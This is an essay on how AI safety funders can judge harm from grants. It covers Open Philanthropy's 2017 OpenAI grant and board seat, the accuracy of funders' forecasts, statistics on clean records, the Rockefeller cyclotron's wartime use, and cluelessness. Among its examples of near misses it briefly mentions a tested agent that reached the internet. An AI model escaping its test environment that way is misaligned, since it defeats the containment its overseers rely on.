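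He left in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Neither organisation announced his departure at the time, and the exact date is unknown. Anthropic had raised its first funding round that spring, so he seems to have remained a director of OpenAI for several months while his wife was building a competitor. Open Philanthropy eventually lost its presence on the board because of the family tie it had disclosed in 2017.

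Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board on 8 September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take his seat. One of Loeber's readers replied that the agreement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky might have recommended her but could not have insisted. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat was "for a few years", which fits the reader's account better. If the reader is right, Open Philanthropy had lost any formal claim to a seat by 2020.

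OpenAI's directors had at least two chances to replace its chief executive, Sam Altman. Simon Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that researchers who left in 2021 to form Anthropic had first tried and failed to get the board to push Altman out. Karnofsky was probably still a director then, but nobody has published what he did. Any choice would have been difficult for him, because the researchers were his partner's colleagues and he was supposed to oversee the company.

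In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days and she resigned. Hetzner (2024) reports that in her first long interview about the dismissal, she accused him of repeated dishonesty and said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but if it is accurate, even a director with a full vote could not oversee the company's most consequential product launch. A funder estimating the value of a board seat should lower the estimate because managers may not tell the board everything.

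Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grant. In November 2025, its public page for the grant still had no record of a renewal, the yearly reviews or the deeper review due in 2020, though staff may have done the reviews privately. According to one forum user, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy once said that the board seat had led to good changes, which confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing. This account is second-hand, and such agreements would explain missing details better than the lack of any published review. Open Philanthropy could have published whether the grant met its renewal test without revealing what anyone said in a board meeting.

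Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. OpenAI had no shares in 2017, so that interest can't have influenced the grant, but it is a reason for someone else to assess how the grant turned out.

### The price of an endorsement

Hoffman published his criticism in April 2017. Some people had called the board seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman argued that the low price was a reason to worry. If OpenAI didn't need the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's approval. He expected people deciding a year later how to help with AI safety to take the grant as an endorsement. If they also saw that Open Philanthropy funded most other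 safety groups, and that those groups had not criticised OpenAI, they would think everybody agreed.

His readers were divided. One doubted that OpenAI needed anybody's approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. Another had never heard anyone infer from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. A third pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received, so $30 million might matter more to OpenAI than the 3 percent suggested. Hoffman answered that this made the grant worse, because the money would then help to expand an organisation whose work he thought increased the danger. If the grant did not pay for a real expansion, OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement.

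Hoffman's dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out the possibility that influence outweighs either drawback. One reader suggested that OpenAI might also have valued Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman replied that OpenAI could have had the advice without the grant by inviting Karnofsky to talk.

By 2024 the criticism was much harsher. One forum user wrote that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be allowed near decisions about AI safety again. They argued that the board seat had achieved little, that the grant had helped OpenAI look safe, and that the relationship had led people to take jobs there. The money could instead have supported an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade.

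Defenders replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to influence OpenAI's governance, not speed up its work. That is only partly right, because Open Philanthropy also wrote that it expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial on its own. Another reader thought paying for the board seat was reasonable and the mistake was failing to keep it.

The grant's effect on who took jobs at OpenAI may matter far more than the money. In 2023, a forum user who admired the grant guessed that people who went to OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had sped up powerful AI by six months to three years. He did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. But if it was responsible for just 1 percent of the effect, it would have brought powerful AI forward by between two and eleven days, about as much as Christiano guessed for his own research on human feedback and language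 models. The forum user's estimate is high by the standards of the field, and the 1 percent is invented. Even so, the calculation shows why a funder should not assume that an endorsement does little harm just because the grant is small.

The same user argued that the grant would be an amazingly good trade if it made the race to powerful AI 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on making AI safe. A sceptic answered that a speed-up of 0.1 percent might outweigh the 5 percent gain in focus. If powerful AI was 15 years away in 2017, a 0.001 percent speed-up would bring it forward by about an hour, and a 0.1 percent speed-up by about five days. The sceptic admitted to being unsure, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how focused OpenAI was or how much of that focus came from the seat.

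Karnofsky gave Patel his own defence of the grant. He agreed that faster AI leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, but said, "I don't think it's the only consideration". He thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's record from the grant's, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

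He is right to separate OpenAI's overall effect from the grant's, since OpenAI could have been harmful overall even if the grant made it less so. But this defence requires evidence that the board seat changed something, and he gave Patel no example.

### What OpenAI would have done without the money

The most detailed account of the counterfactual comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who said in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had looked back at some of the communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. We can identify him as the commenter because the same remarks appear on the forum page for his account. He is a good source because he had access to the people and the records, but he was also defending a grant made with his own money.

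Moskovitz saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant, which came more than a year after OpenAI began. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so held its next fundraising and created its for-profit arm before 2019, when it actually did both. Alternatively, the first donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI progress slightly and doubted that it had sped it up.

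Another commenter replied that the length of OpenAI's runway, the time before its money ran out, might have mattered a great deal. OpenAI had to produce something impressive enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft, and nobody could predict which experiments would work. He compared the research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. With $30 million, a laboratory gets 30 draws, and its chance of at least one breakthrough is

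1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26.

The commenter acknowledged that the value of an extra $30 million depends on how much money the laboratory already has. If OpenAI could otherwise afford 100 draws, the grant would raise its chance of a breakthrough from about 63 to 73 percent. If it could already afford 300, the chance would rise only from about 95 to 96 percent.

Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had been on the board of Vicarious, which was purely a research laboratory for most of its life, and had watched it raise money many times without needing one great breakthrough. Smaller signs of progress were enough, as long as somebody got excited about the story. If OpenAI had run out of money, it would have needed to replace only $30 million, at any price, rather than raise $1 billion at once. In theory, it could also have drawn on the $1 billion in pledges.

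He is persuasive about how investors behave, but less so about the pledges. Elon Musk, one of the main donors, stopped his direct donations in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, reportedly a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending at roughly $32 million. An extra $10 million a year was therefore equal to nearly a third of its annual spending, even though the grant was only 3 percent of the pledges.

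So the money mattered to OpenAI in the short term, but OpenAI could very probably have replaced it. It is unclear whether the grant made AI arrive sooner or later. With less money, OpenAI might have run fewer experiments in 2018, but it might also have turned to commercial investors a year earlier, taken more of their money and moved faster from then on. Either way, the effect was probably small compared with the effects of the endorsement and the board seat.

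### Judging the decision by what people knew in 2017

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. A drunk driver who gets home safely still made a bad decision, and a careful driver can be hit by a falling tree without having made one. The bias is especially unfair to funders who practise hits-based giving, since they expect most of their grants to fail.

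Opinions of this grant, made in March 2017, have changed with the news about OpenAI. In July 2023, after OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling very powerful AI, one forum user wrote that the grant seemed to have turned out well. Another pointed out that the promise would amount to a tiny fraction of the computing power OpenAI would have by 2027. On the weekend after the board dismissed Altman that November, a third thought the decision to make the grant might prove to be a major mistake or, less probably, one of the best ever made. The harshest criticism came after Altman returned as chief executive.

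Results are still some evidence about the quality of a decision. Suppose funders make half of all risky grants carefully and half carelessly, and that 30 percent of the careful ones and 60 percent of the careless ones turn out badly. Of the grants that turn out badly, the share that funders made carelessly is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67.

A bad result therefore raises the chance of carelessness from 50 to 67 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that the funder was careless. Investigators should look for warnings made at the time. The funder was unlucky if nobody could have foreseen the problem, but had a chance to respond if somebody described it publicly before most of the money had gone out.

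In early 2017, Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI mostly did capabilities work, that two of Open Philanthropy's own advisers worked there, and that Karnofsky would have one vote on a board otherwise made up of insiders. Nobody could have been expected to predict ChatGPT, Microsoft's investment or the founding of Anthropic at that point. Hoffman described the problem of endorsement only weeks after the grant was announced, when two of the three yearly payments were probably still to come.

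On that evidence, wanting the seat was reasonable. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI would become one of the most important organisations in the world, when many clever people would have dismissed the idea. If a laboratory is going to be that powerful whatever a foundation does, it is valuable to have a board member who worries about the dangers, even if he loses most of the votes.

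Open Philanthropy did not handle the risks well enough for a grant of this size. Even without knowing how the grant would turn out, it should have published an estimate of the harm from faster progress and had somebody without friends at OpenAI argue against the grant. It should also have addressed the endorsement directly, for instance by stating that the grant was not advice to work at OpenAI. Instead it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

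A stopping rule would also have helped somewhat. If the payments came every March, the third was due in March 2019, the same month OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. A clause that paused the grant after any change of legal structure would have forced Open Philanthropy to decide whether it still approved of the grant. Withholding $10 million would have had little effect on a company about to receive $1 billion from Microsoft, but prospective employees might have learned from a public refusal that Open Philanthropy objected to the change.

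Open Philanthropy's most avoidable mistake was probably the short term of its board seat. It argued that OpenAI might be decisive if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, yet it seems to have secured the seat for only three. It could have asked for a longer term, or for the right to name Karnofsky's successor. Altman might have refused, since by Moskovitz's account he would have been happy for Open Philanthropy to join or not. But Open Philanthropy had nothing to lose by asking, and OpenAI was never again going to need $10 million a year as much as it did in 2017.

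## How far consequences can be foreseen

A funder makes forecasts when it estimates the chance of harm or agrees on events that will pause a grant. Some funders have checked how accurate their forecasts were, but mostly for events that came within a few years and were easy to observe.

### Funders' own records

Open Philanthropy's form for recommending a grant had an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a deadline. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false. In one, an investigator gave a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by the start of 2018.

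Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each prediction, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance gets

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens, or (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Someone who gave every prediction a 68 percent chance would score about the same as the staff if 68 percent of the predictions came true.

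The score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Resolution means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. About half of the predicted events came true, so staff could have achieved nearly perfect calibration by saying 50 percent every time, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Their calibration was good, but they scored only 0.037 for resolution, out of a possible 0.25. One likely reason for the low resolution is that they spent seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

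| Probability given | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that staff were overconfident when they gave a probability above 90 percent. That conclusion depends on eight predictions, five of which came true. Forecasters who are right 95 percent of the time would have a less than 1 percent chance of missing three or more out of eight. The overconfidence is therefore probably real, but eight predictions are too few to show how large it is.

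The top row matters more for downside risk, because the harms that worry funders are usually ones they consider unlikely. Staff gave these 44 events an average chance of 6 percent, and 11 percent of them happened. The difference could easily be bad luck. But if a funder underestimated the chance of harm by the same proportion in the earlier invented grant to an AI developer, the true chance would be well above the break-even value.

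Staff usually scored their own predictions and may have been generous in doubtful cases. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and staff had marked 115 as impossible or not worth the effort to assess, some because they were worded too vaguely. About half of all predictions covered two years or less. The longer ones were no less accurate, but Prieto suspects staff avoided long-range predictions about things that looked hard to predict.

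Prieto's examples cover topics such as hiring, renewals and corporate pledges on hen welfare, but none is about whether a grant would do harm. Coefficient Giving still encourages its grantmakers to make predictions, although it closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026. It does not appear to have published a newer tally.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly funds health programmes in poor countries, found a similar pattern. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. They slightly underestimated the chances of unlikely events and slightly overestimated the chances of likely ones. For example, events they had given an average chance of 17 percent happened 25 percent of the time. They also expected work, including their own, to finish sooner than it did.

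GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* compares the estimated results of two grants in Nigeria with the original forecasts. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates that it prevented 7,900. It had expected a programme of vitamin A supplements to prevent 2,200 deaths and now thinks it prevented about 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had believed and more would have received supplements anyway. Twelve days after publishing these reviews, GiveWell found a mistake that had roughly halved its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its funding for the vaccination programme.

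GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, from June 2026, describes two further surprises. GiveWell had provided about $65 million for chlorine dispensers, but about a third as many people as expected were using them. The charity's routine monitoring had missed this, and GiveWell learned of it only through a separate study in Kenya. In Tanzania, the share of clinics stocking a pneumonia medicine rose from about 48 to 90 percent after GiveWell paid for advice to the government. But the government was already working towards this, so GiveWell couldn't tell how much the advice had helped.

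GiveWell can draw on trials of vaccines and vitamins, surveys that count children, and staff who specialise in estimating effects. Even so, one forecast was too low by almost half and another was about five times too high. A funder of AI research has no trial to start from and no count of deaths to check afterwards, so it should expect its estimates of downstream effects to be worse.

The closest thing to an outside check on AI safety grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere 2021), which reviews 23 early grants by the Long-Term Future Fund. At least two years after the grants, Sempere searched for public information about what each had produced. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and 6 had gone worse. He found very little information about the other 6, which had received 36 percent of the money. Some of the grantees he contacted had done work that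 was unpublished or hard to find, so the lack of information didn't mean failure.

Sempere's rating categories ran from "more successful than expected" to "not successful", with none for harm. A project that accidentally helped developers build more capable systems could have received the top rating for producing what it promised. Sempere also reviewed a grant for videos about AI safety. Their average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he couldn't tell whether they had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

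Funders can also fail to foresee success. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The programme now trains about 100 people at a time in AI safety research, and it reports that more than 80 percent of its former participants work in the field. Some of them work at the largest AI companies, and nobody has fully assessed the effects of that.

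### Forecasts ten years ahead

Most of the serious harm from an AI grant might come a decade or more later. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been. He looked for earlier studies, considered scoring old forecasts himself, and then commissioned new research. He learned little, mainly because people had seldom written forecasts that others could score.

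One forecast from 1964 was that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." It didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be, so nobody could tell whether it came true. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was much better because anyone could compare it with measurements. But few forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90 percent.

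A forecaster can also look accurate by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world's population will grow. To detect this, researchers need to compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the current trend. The old studies rarely had such a method, and most of the forecasters did not expect anyone to check their work.

The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts thousands of questions about politics and economics. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed from other people's accounts. Tetlock's questions were carefully worded, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly. Muehlhauser admitted that most of the staff's questions were imprecise, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible, or far too laborious,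 to define exactly.

Estimates of harm can be very hard to score. A funder can score a precise forecast, such as "an AI developer will ask for the benchmark's private tasks by June." But the funder's main concern is whether the benchmark speeds up dangerous AI, which would take years of research to settle and might never be settled. Funders should still make the precise forecasts, as long as they remember that being right about the request doesn't mean they are right about the danger.

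Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects like AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 percent.

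A later survey had the same result. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, an OpenAI model scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out that the model had solved only 5 of 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them, so the jump was smaller than it looked. By spring 2026 the experts had raised their expectations of AI's overall effects, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

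Berger made the same mistake. He writes in his letter that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who expected very powerful AI soon made much better predictions than he did.

Forecasters overestimate some kinds of progress and underestimate others, so a funder can't correct for their errors by assuming that everything will happen sooner. In the 2022 tournament, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Prieto (2023) checked 69 of them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* and found that forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall they did only slightly better than chance. A funder should therefore consider how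 a grant would turn out if progress were faster or slower than expected, especially if the grant would be safe only when society has plenty of time to prepare.

The 2022 tournament also found that people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term dangers than people who did badly. This makes it hard to know whom to trust about those dangers. A reviewer's good short-term record is still a reason to listen to them about whether a developer will copy a method next year, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge whether copying it would eventually cause a catastrophe.

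### Learning from a clean record

A funder can learn what it couldn't forecast by making many grants, noticing which ones do harm and adjusting. This works for common problems such as late reports, but it is very slow for rare disasters.

Coefficient Giving's public list shows 226 AI safety grants in 2025. Suppose that none of them ever causes a disaster, and that everyone would know if one had. How high could the true rate of disasters still be? If each grant has an independent chance h of causing one, the chance that all 226 turn out safely is (1 − h)^226. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the highest rate the record leaves open is the one that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

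(1 − h)^226 = 0.05, so h = 0.013.

That rate is 1.3 percent, or about one grant in 75. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of safe cases, gives the same answer (3 / 226). At that rate, a funder would cause an average of three disasters for every 226 grants, so this one would have been lucky to cause none.

| True rate of disasters | Average number in 226 grants | Chance of seeing none |
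|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.05 | 96% |

A record of 226 safe grants would be good evidence against a rate of 1 harmful grant in 50, but it would hardly help a funder distinguish 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000. If the funder began by thinking those last two rates equally likely, the record would lower its confidence in 1 in 500 only from 50 to 40 percent.

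If a disaster would do more than about 75 times as much harm as each safe grant does good, 226 safe grants cannot rule out that the whole programme does more harm than good. To bring the upper limit on the disaster rate down to 1 in 1,000, the funder would need about 3,000 safe grants, which would take 13 years at the 2025 pace. By then, the AI systems and the grants would have changed so much that the early grants would be weak evidence about the new ones.

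The real limit is higher, because a funder doesn't see every harm. If people could trace only a quarter of disasters back to the grants that caused them, the limit would be four times as high, about 5 percent. Harm also takes time to appear. ChatGPT came out five years after the first successful project on RLHF, so a clean record for grants made in 2025 means very little in 2026.

Grants are also not independent. If the 226 grants rest on only 20 theories about how to make AI safer, and all the grants based on one theory succeed or fail together, the funder has 20 pieces of evidence instead of 226. The highest disaster rate consistent with having seen none is then about 14 percent per theory.

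Funders can learn somewhat faster from near misses, which happen more often than disasters. Examples include an attempt to buy private test data, a paper that a reviewer stopped days before publication, and a tested agent that reached the internet but did no damage. If 2 percent of grants had a near miss, 226 grants would produce four or five, enough to look for common causes. This is another reason to protect recipients who report incidents honestly. But some disasters may have no milder version, so a low number of near misses could be falsely reassuring.

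### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence can also make a technology harder to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science policy, argued that people trying to control a technology face a dilemma. Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time they know what harm the technology does, other people have built on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

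Technologies become hard to change as companies buy equipment, workers learn skills and customers form habits. In 2017 a few people at OpenAI could have dropped RLHF. By 2023 there was far more evidence about its effects, but other companies were adopting it and OpenAI's main product depended on it.

One of the clearest examples from philanthropy comes from the Rockefeller Foundation, whose crop research Karnofsky cited as a great success. In April 1940 the foundation promised the University of California $1.15 million for a new cyclotron, a machine that speeds up charged particles with an electric field while a magnet bends their paths. Ernest Lawrence, who had just won a Nobel Prize for inventing the cyclotron, wanted one with a magnet 184 inches (4.7 metres) across to study the atomic nucleus. Smaller cyclotrons had already made radioactive materials for medical research. Raymond Fosdick,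 the foundation's president, saw the new machine as a symbol of humanity's hunger for knowledge.

A large magnet can also separate two forms of uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for a uranium bomb. When charged uranium atoms fly through a magnetic field, the lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve than the rest, so a container in the right place can catch them. After the United States entered the Second World War, Lawrence's team used the unfinished cyclotron's magnet to develop the calutron, a machine that separates uranium this way. *The New World*, the official history of the American atomic programme, describes this work (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962). The government built more than 1,000 calutrons in Tennessee, which carried out the last stage of enrichment for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The bomb killed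 roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of that year.

When the foundation made the grant, a well-informed reviewer might have listed "helps somebody build an atomic bomb" among its possible harms, but would probably have called it very unlikely. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms in December 1938, and by 1940 newspapers were speculating about uranium explosives. A few weeks before the grant, the physicist Alfred Nier had used a magnet to separate a sample of uranium-235 too small to see. But the United States was not at war, and most physicists doubted that magnets could ever separate useful amounts.

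By 1942 the military use was obvious to the people involved, but they were working in secret for the government. The foundation could not have stopped them by withholding a payment or writing a strict stopping rule into the grant agreement, because the government would have taken the magnet for the war anyway.

It is also unclear how much difference the grant made. The American bomb project cost about $2 billion, more than 1,700 times as much as the grant, so the government could easily have paid for a magnet. The grant saved time, perhaps some months. With a delay of months, Japan might have surrendered before the uranium bomb was ready. However, the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which came from reactors and did not depend on calutrons.

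More than 80 years after the grant, with most of the records open, nobody can say with confidence whether it did more good than harm. Historians still disagree about whether the bombings shortened the war and saved lives. Lawrence finished the cyclotron after the war, and in 1948 physicists used it to make the first artificial pions, particles that help to explain what holds the nucleus together. Doctors later used its beams to treat patients.

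Some dangers are easier to foresee. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them, because much of the danger follows from the organism's chemistry. How Lawrence's magnet was used depended on a war, a secret government decision and a technical problem that most experts thought unsolvable. AI grants are usually closer to Lawrence's case, since their effects depend on what companies and governments decide to do. But a funder can sometimes find a danger in the technology itself. If anyone can download a model that can design a dangerous virus, a reviewer can see the problem without predicting how companies or governments will act.

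### Cluelessness

Some philosophers argue that the difficulty goes deeper than a lack of data. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If the value of an act depends on all its consequences, this seemingly good act was perhaps a terrible mistake, and the bandit had no way of knowing.

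Everyday acts can have effects like this too. Which child a couple conceives depends on timing, so delaying one of them by a few minutes may lead to a different child being born. That child will meet other people and change the timing of their lives, and after some centuries the whole population may be different. Lenman argued that the effects of an act grow in this way, whereas an earlier philosopher, J. J. C. Smart, had assumed that they die away like ripples on a pond. If so, the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and Lenman concluded that consequences can't be the main thing that makes an act right or wrong.

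The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no reason to think the woman more likely to be the ancestor of a tyrant than of somebody who would stop one. If unknown good and unknown harm are equally likely, their expected value is zero, and only the foreseeable effects should influence the decision. Lenman did not accept this. One difficulty is that when we assign equal chances to outcomes we know nothing about, those chances can depend on how we divide the outcomes. Someone who divides them into "harmful" and "not harmful" would give harm a chance of one half, while someone who divides them into "harmful", "neutral" and "good" would give it a third.

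Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the reply that unknown effects cancel out worked in some cases. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she distinguished simple cluelessness, where there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour either option, from complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Helping somebody across a road is a case of simple cluelessness. It will change who is born centuries later, but there is no more reason to expect a bad outcome from helping than from not helping, so these distant effects give nobody a reason not to help.

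Giving money to prevent malaria saves children's lives and probably changes the size of the population. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might put more strain on water and land. Both arguments are serious and have some evidence behind them, so a donor can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

AI grants often involve complex cluelessness. The hypothetical benchmark could warn governments, speed up developers or give false reassurance. If it sped up AI progress, society would have less time to prepare, but perhaps a more careful company would stay in the lead. A reviewer could write at length about each of these possibilities. They are not symmetrical, so the reviewer can't assume that they cancel out.

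A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose a grant will certainly do 10 units of good in the next few years. Its long-run effect will be 1,000 units of good with probability p, or 1,000 units of harm otherwise. Its total expected value is

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p).

If p is 50 percent, the long-run terms cancel and the grant is worth 10. If p is 45 percent, it is worth −90, and if p is 55 percent, it is worth 110. The grant becomes harmful once p falls below 49.5 percent. A funder whose evidence supports anything from 45 to 55 percent can't tell whether the grant is good, and proving that the short-run benefit is 12 instead of 10 would hardly help.

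One response is to pick the most plausible value of p and act on it. This produces a decision, but one that depends on a number the funder could just as reasonably have set slightly higher or lower. Another response is to count only the effects that the funder can estimate. A health charity can defend that policy, but an AI safety funder can't apply it consistently. Such a funder makes grants in the hope of affecting the long run, so it can't count the catastrophe a grant might prevent and ignore the one it might help to cause.

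Cluelessness also applies to refusing a grant. If a funder turns down the benchmark, the researchers will do something else, perhaps at an AI company, and governments may miss a warning. These effects are just as hard to foresee as those of funding it, so cluelessness doesn't justify doing nothing or treating every refusal as safe.

I think nobody can estimate the total effect of most grants, but some are more uncertain than others. We have much better reason to expect harm from publishing instructions for making a deadly virus than from holding a conference. The long-run effects of both are unknown in detail, but publishing the instructions would directly cause great harm, which only something very surprising could outweigh.

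### Choosing steps that a funder can take back

Collingridge advised spending less effort on predicting effects and more on choosing options that people can correct. He preferred decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to fix. A funder can follow this advice without knowing what the mistakes will be.

Suppose a team has built an AI tool that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm if it releases the tool to everyone. Releasing it now has an expected value of zero. Instead, the funder could pay for a trial with a few selected users, at a cost of 5 units including the delay, and support a public release only if the trial goes well. If the trial gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, the plan is worth

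0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 25.

The funder still can't predict what the tool will do, but the funder gains by learning something from the trial before deciding. If the trial gave the right answer only 55 percent of the time, the plan would be worth zero, and at any lower accuracy the funder would lose by running the trial. A trial with friendly university users might show whether the tool works but nothing about what criminals would do with it.

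The usefulness of a trial also depends on what others do. If another group is about to release the same tool, delaying this one may protect nobody. And even when a funder can reverse its own decision, it may not be able to reverse the effects on others. If it stops paying for a training course, the graduates will still know what they learned. Similarly, the Rockefeller Foundation could not have taken back Lawrence's magnet in 1942.

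It is still easier to tell which steps can be reversed than to foresee their long-run effects. Publishing the benchmark's recordings is permanent, for example, while keeping them private for a year is not. The funder should therefore put the steps that teach it most before the ones it can't undo. For the benchmark, that could mean testing a few agents privately and asking former developers to judge how much the recordings would help with training, before anyone decides what to publish.
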